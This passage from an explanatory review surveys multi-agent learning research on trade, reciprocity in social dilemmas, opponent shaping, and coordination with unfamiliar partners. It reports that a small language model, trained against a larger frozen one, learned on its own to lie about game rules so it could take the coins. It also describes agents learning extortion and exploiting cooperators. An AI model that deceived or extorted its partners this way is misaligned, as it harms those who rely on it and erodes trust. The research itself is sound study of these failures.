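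The agents learned to specialise and trade, and apples became cheaper when apple trees were more common. Johanson and colleagues then divided the map into an apple-rich region, a mixed one and a banana-rich one. When agents could walk anywhere, one apple traded for one banana across the map. When thin walls blocked movement but not trade, an apple cost about two thirds of a banana at one border and one and a half bananas at the other. When the walls were too thick to trade across, prices reached the permitted extremes of one third of a banana and three bananas.

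When the middle region had a quarter of its usual trees, four of the eight agents based there became merchants. They bought fruit cheaply on one side and sold it on the other, and earned 22% to 32% more than neighbours in the same role who did not trade this way. No merchants appeared when the region had at least half its usual trees.

The agents started with no knowledge of trade, and Johanson and colleagues had to design the world carefully for them to learn it. Besides fixing the roles, the researchers added a penalty for going hungry. Without it, almost no trade emerged, because agents ate their fruit immediately or spent their time slowly harvesting the kind they preferred. The penalty gave them a reason to carry spare fruit, which they could then try to exchange. Quadrupling the penalty for walking also stopped most trade, and an older learning algorithm failed to produce trade even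 with the standard settings.

The most important aid was an automatic swap. When two nearby agents made compatible offers, the software exchanged the fruit in a single step, so neither could take the other's fruit without giving its own. When agents had only simple actions for dropping fruit or giving it away, they did not learn to trade, because an agent that gives fruit away only loses by it until another has learned to give something back. Human traders solve this problem with property rights and shared customs, and Johanson and colleagues say they left open how agents could develop these themselves.

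## Can agents learn to cooperate without being exploited?

In the grid worlds, researchers got agents to cooperate mainly by changing their rewards, and selfish outsiders could often exploit those agents. A more robust agent would pursue only its own reward but still cooperate with partners who cooperate, and lose little to those who don't. Tit for tat does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Getting agents to learn a similar strategy is difficult, especially in games where cooperation takes more than choosing one of two moves.

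### Why selfish learners end up defecting

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the usual payoffs are 3 points each if both agents cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose two untrained agents start by cooperating half the time, whatever the other does. Each then averages 1.5 points when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so naive training makes defection more likely.

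Cooperating could still earn the agent more later if the partner reciprocates. The partner's cooperation in the next round is worth about 3.5 points to the agent, or 3.15 if the agent values next-round points at 90% of current ones. To make up for the 1.5 points lost now, the partner would have to be about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. An untrained partner is rarely that responsive, and its own training also pushes it towards defection. Once both agents mostly defect, they seldom try cooperation and have little chance of discovering that it could work.

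In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners on a version of the game where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −2. The pairs averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection. The agents valued each round at 96% of the one before, so they had reason to think ahead. Caring about the future, which *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) links to cooperation, was not enough to make these agents cooperate.

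Two naive learners trained side by side usually end up defecting, but cooperation can emerge under special conditions. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) recounts that agents that start with overly optimistic estimates of their rewards can learn Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats a move that went well and switches after one that went badly. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites a result that selfish learners can reach the best collective outcome if they update only after rare, random meetings in a large population.

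### Language models lose their cooperative habits

Language models might have been an exception, because they learn habits of cooperation from human text before they play any games. Piche and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm, a game without messages.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls each round. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and the players value at least one kind differently. Both players can see all the values. They propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If together they ask for more than there are, they split the items in proportion to their requests.

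In Trust-and-Split, by contrast, the players have to rely on messages to find out which of them values the coins more. In both games, greedy players claim everything, and cooperative players leave items to whoever values them more. These are the average payoffs per player and round in the three games:

| Game | Both players greedy | Both players cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 |
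| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 |

Under naive training, every model ended up at or near the greedy payoff in every game. In the two item-division games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

The cooperation that models show before training may also depend more on how the moves are labelled than on the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperate nearly 100% of the time when the moves in a prisoner's dilemma are labelled Cooperate and Defect, whatever the payoffs. When the labels were Circle and Square, all four models in the study mixed the two moves erratically. This supports Piche and colleagues' decision to call the moves A and B.

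In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins. They probably had no reason to lie, since no message would change the proposal of a partner that always claims everything.

Lying became worthwhile against a more trusting partner. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large one's expense. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the small model had scissors. The small model falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and should get them, and GPT-OSS-120B gave way. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic of the proposals but did not consider whether the other player might be deceiving it. A single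 run against GPT-5 nano had a similar outcome.

These opponents were frozen, as in Lewis and colleagues' negotiation experiments, so they could not learn to distrust the claim. Both also ran at low reasoning effort, and neither is close to the best models of late 2026. The result still shows that a small model can find a profitable lie through trial and error, without anyone suggesting it.

Rewarding the agents for both players' payoffs stops them from being greedy but makes them easy to exploit: they scored 17.5 against greedy agents, which scored 50.6. Asking for reciprocity in the prompt is not enough either. Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model detailed instructions to play tit for tat, which worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not reliably produce cooperation in the other two games.

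### Changing what the co-player learns

Naive training ignores the fact that the co-player is learning from the agent's behaviour. Foerster and colleagues built this into the update itself. Their method, LOLA (short for the paper's title), was the first form of what researchers now call opponent shaping. Instead of asking which policy does best against the co-player as it is now, a LOLA agent asks which policy will do best after the co-player has taken its next learning step. The update is

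$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the agent and its co-player, V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns, and δ and η are their learning step sizes. The first added term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies two parts. The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₂ shows which changes in the co-player would benefit the agent, and the double gradient shows how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the co-player learns. Their product favours policies that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that helps the agent.

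In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cooperate without being exploited by making its cooperation depend on the co-player's. If the agent cooperates more often after the co-player does, the co-player's ordinary learning update pushes it towards cooperation.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and 81% of the agents played tit for tat, compared with 21% of the naive learners. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers were surprised that the agents had rediscovered this strategy. An individual agent also did better by using LOLA. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28, while another naive learner averaged −1.99.

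Foerster and colleagues also tried the method in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. The basic method needs access to the co-player's weights. When the agents instead had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

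LOLA also assumes that the co-player is a naive learner. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, since each is trying to shape the other. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to influence the other without adapting in return. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of weights, so doubling the size of the network roughly quadruples it. This rules LOLA out for large language models.

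An agent that can shape what others learn can teach them to accept a bad deal as well as to cooperate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the first work to apply shaping to language models, trained agents both to exploit their co-players and to bring about cooperation.

### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, does not need the co-player's weights. It assumes that the co-player tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the higher that action's expected return. An agent can then influence the co-player by changing the return the co-player gets from its actions. If the co-player helped the agent earlier and the agent now helps it in return, the co-player's earlier action yields more, so the co-player will choose that action more often.

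Where an ordinary policy-gradient update uses an action's advantage, Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\,\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

A¹ is the agent's own advantage and A² is the co-player's. The sum includes the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds. The discount factor γ sets how quickly their weight shrinks with age, and β scales the whole extra term.

Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and a cooperative move lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 1.5. The move's own advantage is −1, so ordinary training would make it less likely. If there has been one earlier round, in which the agent did 2 points better than expected, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The extra term is then 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.43, and the total is +1.43, so training makes the move more likely. If the agent did 2 points worse than expected in the earlier round, the extra term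 is −2.43 and the total is −3.43, so training discourages the move more strongly than ordinary training would.

The signs are reversed for a selfish move that gains the agent 1 point and costs the other player 1.5:

| Move | Ordinary training | After a good round | After a bad round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −1 | +1.43 | −3.43 |
| Selfish | +1 | −1.43 | +3.43 |

The agent learns to reciprocate, helping a co-player after things have gone well and acting selfishly after they have gone badly. It also gradually forgets, so with these numbers, a single good round is no longer enough to make cooperating worthwhile ten rounds later.

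The formula encourages the agent to be kind after a good round, whether the co-player was generous or the agent cheated successfully. Tit for tat does the same, since a player who has just defected against a cooperator goes back to cooperating.

A large β can lead agents to do badly themselves while hurting the co-player, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, which increases the extra term. Piche and colleagues saw this happen, so they chose the smallest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play in each game. It ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

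Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes when both players are in equilibrium, which they present as an advantage because the method does not disturb stable outcomes. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so once training has settled there, the extra term does nothing to move the agents out of it. This may be why training agents against stored copies of their past selves can help. In Piche and colleagues' Split No-Comm experiments, agents trained with past copies averaged 111 per round, while those trained without them stayed at 83, the greedy level. In Trust-and-Split, however, removing the past copies made no real difference.

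Duque and colleagues' agents, which used small neural networks, learned something close to tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also tested their method in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a scale where random play gets 0, and none of the other methods scored above 0.94. This is promising, but the agent was the best of ten training runs, so its score does not show how the method usually performs.

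### What it achieved with language models

Piche and colleagues trained eight copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in each game and paired them with agents that always cooperate or always defect. Trust-and-Split is too complex for hand-written players, so they used agents trained on the summed reward as cooperators and naively trained agents as defectors. In each pair of numbers below, the Advantage Alignment agent's average reward comes first.

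| Co-player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator | 134 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |

Against defectors, the agents lost only slightly more than a greedy player would have. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round, when they cooperated before they knew their opponent was a defector.

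The Trust-and-Split average of 41.6 combines two very different outcomes. Two of the eight runs ended at the greedy level of 27.5, so the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. In those six runs, agents claimed nearly all the coins with the winning hand and almost none with the losing one. A developer who trained only one agent would therefore have had a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy one.

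In the most demanding test, which GPT-OSS-120B had failed, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate instead, because nothing else they tried earned more. This is much stronger evidence than good results against a fixed defector, although a more inventive attacker might still find a weakness.

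When Piche and colleagues removed only the extra term, all three training runs in each game produced greedy agents, so the term was necessary to prevent this.

It is less clear how widely the method works, because the only successful examples with language models come from the Qwen 2.5 family and two-player games. Piche and colleagues tried it on one other model, Olmo3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen. In all three runs, the output became increasingly random after about 400 steps and then malformed. The unsuccessful Qwen runs also began to produce text that did not follow the instructions. These are general training failures, which different settings might prevent.

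Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce Duque and colleagues' original prisoner's dilemma result with small networks. No code was available for that experiment, so they rebuilt it from the paper, and none of their six runs succeeded. Their version may differ from the original in some important detail, and Piche and colleagues have released the code for the language-model version. Still, the method is likely to be sensitive to its settings.

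Training also requires the co-player's advantages, which can only be calculated with access to its rewards, though the finished agent does not need them. Researchers who control both players can easily supply this information, but companies training competing agents would have to share it.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how good a move is for the other player by asking how good it would be for itself if their positions were reversed. This works if both players face the same kind of choice, even when the exact payoffs differ. The agent learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own expected reward and another that subtracts it. It normally follows the first, but switches to the second for a while when the other player's moves are worth much less to the agent than it would expect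 from a cooperator. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had earlier built a similar switch between cooperation and defection, but they had to train policies for both players in advance.

Without the switch, an ordinary selfish learner exploited the cooperative agent. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and cheating a cooperator gives 4, the selfish learner averaged 3.7 and the cooperative agent 0.7. With the switch, the same kind of learner came to cooperate, and the two agents together earned 5.99 of a possible 6. Two selfish learners together earned only 2.

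Retaliation was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. The switching agent often punished the other by temporarily removing it from the game, which meant the other agent couldn't help clean the river. The pair's total was 16, compared with 18 when the agent cooperated unconditionally and 14 for two selfish learners, though all three figures varied a good deal between runs.

### Varied co-players instead of a special rule

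Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that none of these extra methods are necessary. They used ordinary reinforcement learning and got selfish agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by changing whom the agents played against.

Their agents were small recurrent networks, which can store information about earlier rounds of a game. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In half the games, an agent played another learning agent, and in the other half it played a fixed strategy that the researchers generated at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

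Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was a standard form of policy gradient. In the other, the agent learned to predict how games unfold and used the predictions to plan. Both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other. To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process one step at a time.

The agent first trained only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out in the first rounds what kind of player it faced, then play whatever did best against that player. Its weights didn't change during the game, so this learning took place entirely in its memory, which researchers call in-context learning.

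This flexibility made the agent vulnerable. Weis and colleagues froze it and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson had shown in 2012 that extortion is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, one extortionate strategy cooperates 85% of the time after both players cooperated, half the time after only the other player defected, 27% of the time after only it defected, and never after both defected. The other player's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.9 points per round and the extortioner about 3.7. Constant defection would earn the other player only 1 point. An agent that looks for the best reply during the game will find this one and accept the unequal deal.

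Weis and colleagues then took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative. Each pressured the other to cooperate more and adapted to the other's pressure during the game, and training then reinforced the more cooperative play. Two extortioners of Press and Dyson's kind, which cannot adapt, would soon get stuck in mutual defection, because neither cooperates after both have defected.

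In the full experiment, the fixed strategies force the agents to remain adaptable, which gives each a reason to extort the other, and both do. Meulemans and colleagues had earlier described a similar route to cooperation, but with some agents that learned quickly and others that learned slowly. Here each agent adapts quickly within a game and slowly through changes to its weights.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game what it was playing against, giving it either the fixed strategy's five numbers or a signal that the co-player was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents played only each other. In both cases the agents ended up defecting. An agent that knows its co-player in advance, or always plays the same kind, has no need to adapt during the game, and others gain nothing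 by pressuring an agent that doesn't adapt.

The second experiment also helps reconcile this result with Piche and colleagues' finding. Piche and colleagues' naively trained language models could adapt during a conversation, but they practised only with copies of themselves, and small networks trained that way also defected. Adding past copies without the Advantage Alignment term did not help the language models, perhaps because past versions of one agent vary much less than random strategies. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach suits language models, which already learn in context, but did not test any.

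The process also appears fragile. When Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extortioners against each other with the standard method, the pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Meulemans and colleagues' method, for which no code was available. They reproduced its ability to shape a naive learner but not its training in a mixed population.

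### A norm or a standoff?

When agents cooperate through mutual extortion, each does so because the other can punish defection. This looks more like a standoff than a norm, but human norms also depend partly on sanctions, so the threat of retaliation alone doesn't show which it is. How these agents treat a partner that doesn't retaliate is better evidence.

Piche and colleagues' agents tend to exploit an unconditional cooperator. In Split No-Comm, they took 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7, although an even split of the maximum would have given each about 128. This exploitation was mild compared with that of the greedy agents, but the agents were clearly not following a rule of splitting points evenly with cooperators.

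Lee and colleagues' own agent shows the same pattern more starkly. They used trial and error to discover a learning rule for the prisoner's dilemma, in a population made up mostly of naive learners and copies of the agent. The resulting agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds with a copy of itself, but in only 16% with a naive learner. The learner cooperated in 93% of those rounds, and the agent averaged 3.96 points per round to the learner's 0.90. The learner's cooperation depended on how the agent kept changing its behaviour. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner cooperated only 14% of the time.

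A norm should also outlast the conditions that produced it. Weis and colleagues' pairs of extortioners offer a partial test of this, because they trained together without the fixed strategies that had made them adaptable. Pairs using the predictive method went on to cooperate, but some using the standard method fell back into defection. So cooperation can continue for a while without the original variety of strategies, but it isn't guaranteed to last.

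Two-player games can't show whether an agent would object to a defection that did not affect it, because the only player who can respond to a defection is its victim. Morri and colleagues limited their work to two players partly because it is then clear whom to punish. In a larger group, an agent that retaliates by withholding cooperation also hurts those who did nothing wrong. Duque and colleagues' seven-player orchard had this problem. Their agents kept more of the apple patches alive than ordinary learners did, but the published scores don't show whether they punished the exploiters or simply harvested more carefully.

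## Can trained agents work with partners they have never met?

Two agents that repeatedly meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. The two rules work equally well, so agents that train together learn one or the other by chance. An agent from another training run may have learned the opposite rule. If so, it and an agent from the first pair will block each other every time they meet, although each can easily get past its own training partner.

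In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to work well with a partner it has never practiced with. Researchers mostly study it in fully cooperative games, where neither player can gain by cheating the other.

### Good with copies, bad with strangers

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study this problem. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points.

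Agents trained by self-play in five such kitchens did very well with copies of themselves, but much worse with a network that imitated human play. Carroll and colleagues then tested them with 60 people. The self-play agents did significantly worse than agents that had practised with an imitation of human play, though the gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and adapted to them.

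One kitchen is a ring, so the cooks get in each other's way unless both go around it in the same direction. The self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one, and stood waiting for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other.

Self-play works in chess because an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent expects its opponent to play perfectly, chooses a move worth at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects its partner to play perfectly and chooses a move that could earn 8, but both get only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

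The card game Hanabi leaves even more room for arbitrary conventions. Players try to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. They can't see their own cards, but they can use a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play with the same method but different random seeds and network designs. Each agent scored about 24 when paired with a copy of itself, but agents from different runs averaged 2.5 together. In one of these pairs, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

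### Training with many kinds of partner

Let S(π, ρ, m) be the expected score when an agent with policy π plays with a partner with policy ρ in environment m. Self-play maximises S(π, π, m), so the only partner that counts is a copy. The most direct remedy is to replace the copy with a varied pool of partners P:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\,\big[S(\pi,\rho,m)\big]$$

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents through self-play, varying only the random seed so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each, froze all 96, and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with any of them. Because the partners could not change, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

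Including less skilled partners in the training pool more than doubled the new agent's score with a model that imitated people. Together they delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained agents. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people in this game rarely move. Expert agents seldom stand still, so an agent that trains only with experts gets little practice working around a partner who is in the way.

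In games with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. It also scored higher than agents from a population that had learned together. Researchers pair the members of such a population at random, much as they assign teams at random in leagues for team games, but in a purely cooperative game this encourages all the members to adopt the same conventions.

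Training with a pool of partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour found in that pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless. Every partner in its pool had learned to maximise the score, so none had other preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately varied the conventions in the pool instead of relying on random seeds. In the ring kitchen, the resulting agent scored slightly higher with 25 people than an expert human partner did.

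### Ruling out arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time. But strangers who each pick one of the nine match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out without prior agreement, so strangers should choose it and earn 0.9.

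Their method, other-play, uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, swapping all the red cards with all the blue ones leaves the game the same. If Φ is the set of symmetries and φ(π) is the agent's policy after relabelling, other-play aims for

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,\big[S(\pi,\phi(\pi),m)\big]$$

During training, each agent sees the colours shuffled differently. If one agent starts to use "red" as a code for "play your first card", its partner may see the hint as "blue" in one game and "green" in the next. Using the code therefore doesn't improve their score, and the agents have to rely more on the literal meaning of the hints.

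Hu and colleagues also tried giving agents the extra task of predicting which of their own cards were safe to play. This encourages them to act on what they know about the cards.

| Training | Score with a copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

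Other-play barely reduced the agents' performance when they played with copies of themselves. It still allowed codes that treat all colours alike, because shuffling the colours doesn't change what those codes mean. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Twenty members of a board game club then played with the best other-play agent and with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so those scores were a poor guide to how well it would play with people. The other-play agent did only about as well with people as an earlier, hand-written program, which had scored 15.

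Someone has to supply the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard in general. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by training agents at successive levels, each of which learns the best reply to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead presents a method for learning the symmetries, including some that are not simple relabellings.

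### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

An agent that has learned to cook with anyone in one kitchen may be helpless in the next. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this with ordinary self-play in a constantly changing environment:

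$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim M}\,\big[S(\pi,\pi,m)\big]$$

M is a large collection of environments. The agent practises only with itself, so it is surprising that this helps it work with partners it has never met.

A simple game shows why training on varied layouts might help agents work with new partners. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. If one green square is always at the top and the other at the bottom, "red goes up, blue goes down" works perfectly, but so does the reverse, and agents trained separately may learn different rules. When the agents and squares start in new places every time, neither rule works. The agents need a rule that depends on where both of them are, such as leaving the partner the square it is already approaching. Fewer rules work in every layout, so separate training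 runs are more likely to find compatible ones.

Separately trained agents of this kind scored 0.931 together in a layout they had never seen, where an ideal partner would have scored 0.955. Agents without a memory of the game so far never achieved a positive score. But when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goal squares, so that there were four equally good solutions instead of two, the score fell to 0.40. Variety in the environment therefore reduces the problem of arbitrary choices but doesn't eliminate it. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did worse still, scoring 0.25 in the layout they had trained in and almost nothing in new ones.

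Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents on kitchens it generated. They compared these agents with ones trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by E3T, a leading method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains the agent to predict them. All the methods got 3 billion steps of training. In 100 new kitchens with separately trained partners, the agents from both rival methods scored zero, while the new agents did significantly better. The new agents also beat both rivals on average in the five classic kitchens, even though only the rivals had trained there.

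The zeros are weaker evidence against the rival agents than they seem, because each had trained in only one kitchen. It had probably memorised movements such as "go to the third square from the left" instead of learning how to make soup. The new kitchens were also partly familiar to Jha and colleagues' agents, because the program keeps the walls and counters of the five classic kitchens and rearranges only the pots, ingredients, dishes, delivery points and starting positions. These results therefore don't show how the agents would cope with an unfamiliar floor plan.

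Another 100 million training steps in one classic kitchen made an agent better there but worse in the 100 new ones. Combining varied kitchens with E3T's unpredictable partners lowered the average score in the classic kitchens from 131 to 28. The combined agents were learning about half as fast, so they may have needed more training or larger networks.

### What people thought of these agents

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the different agents, half in the ring kitchen and half in one where cooks can pass onions across a central counter. The agents trained across kitchens delivered significantly more with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but less than E3T agents, which had the advantage of training in the kitchen where they were tested.

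People nevertheless liked the new agents best, rating them the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partners. They rated the version with extra training in the test kitchen better than E3T by a statistically significant margin. The new agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents adapted even to people who were playing badly, which made the agents pleasant to work with but lowered the score.

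Jha and colleagues conclude that agents trained this way develop "general norms", and give avoiding collisions as their example. "Norms" is too strong a word, because nobody tested whether the agents expected people to step aside too, or reacted when they didn't. Both players also receive the same reward, so an agent benefits from getting out of the way. The agents may even have collided less because they were more hesitant in a kitchen they didn't know. The experiments do show a general skill at coordinating that carries over to new partners and rearranged kitchens, which is more than self-play in a single kitchen achieves.

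### Strangers with interests of their own

In a mixed-motive game, a stranger may have different habits and may also be trying to take advantage. Weis and colleagues found that a varied set of co-players can teach selfish agents to reciprocate, but they tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game. DeepMind's Melting Pot measures how agents deal with strangers across many games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with more than 80 tests and 21 games, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

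Agents may train in a game for as long as their developers like, but only with each other. In the test, background players that the agents have never met take some of the places. Leibo and colleagues trained these background players with special rewards to give them particular habits. One in Cleanup, for example, cleans the river only if others are cleaning it. In some tests the agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few strangers, while in others they are in the minority and have to fit in with the background players' habits. Another kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

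An agent's score depends on the average return R of the tested agents, leaving out the background players:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R_min and R_max are the results of the worst and best agents in the same test. If the worst agents collect 10 apples each, the best collect 50 and the tested agents collect 30, the score is 0.5. The worst agents are often ones that move at random, and the best are often "exploiters" trained directly against the background players.

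Many agents did well with their training partners but badly with strangers. Agents trained on the group's total reward did worse overall than selfish ones. In some games they had met only cooperators in training, so background players who defected could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on the group's reward learned to do significantly better than chance. In a game about running chemical reactions, some agents had learned specialised jobs and depended on others to do the rest, so a group of identical copies of one such agent did badly.

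An agent can score highly without cooperating, because exploiting trusting background players also earns a high return. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how the background players fare as well. The agents with a shared reward looked better by this measure, since the background players around them usually earned more.

### What a few messages can add

Melting Pot's games have no language, but even very simple messages can make a large difference when agents deal with people. S#, a learning algorithm from 2018, plays repeated two-player games in which the players' interests partly conflict. It switches between ready-made strategies according to how well they work. Without communication, pairs did not often cooperate, whether they were S# and a person or two people. When players could choose messages from a fixed list before each round, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled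 for both kinds of pair.

Like the symbols that Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators learned to ignore, the messages were not binding. But S#'s designers had tied its messages to the strategy it was following, so it usually did what it proposed, and people could see this over repeated rounds. As with CICERO, this honesty came from the design rather than the reward. Many of the people broke some of their promises, which is partly why two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people did.

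### The Concordia contest

Language-model agents can say anything, rather than choosing from a fixed list of messages. The Concordia contest, held in late 2024, tested whether this helps them cooperate with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each agent described in ordinary English the action it was attempting, and a program called the game master decided what happened.

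The contest had five settings:

- Friends choose a pub for the evening, but some pubs may be closed.
- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The 25 teams wrote the software around a language model, such as its memory and the steps it takes before acting, but did not have to train the model itself. Every entry ran on the same model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The contest therefore tested how well people can design a cooperative agent, not what agents learn from playing together.

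Teams practised on public versions of the settings. The organisers then ran the entries in 14 new scenarios with different times, places and characters. As in Melting Pot, an entry sometimes controlled most of the characters and sometimes only a visitor. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others, so its own payoff was a reasonable measure of cooperation. They rescaled each payoff so that 0 was the worst possible result in that scenario and 1 was the best. For the main ranking, they used Elo ratings, a system from chess based on pairwise wins and losses.

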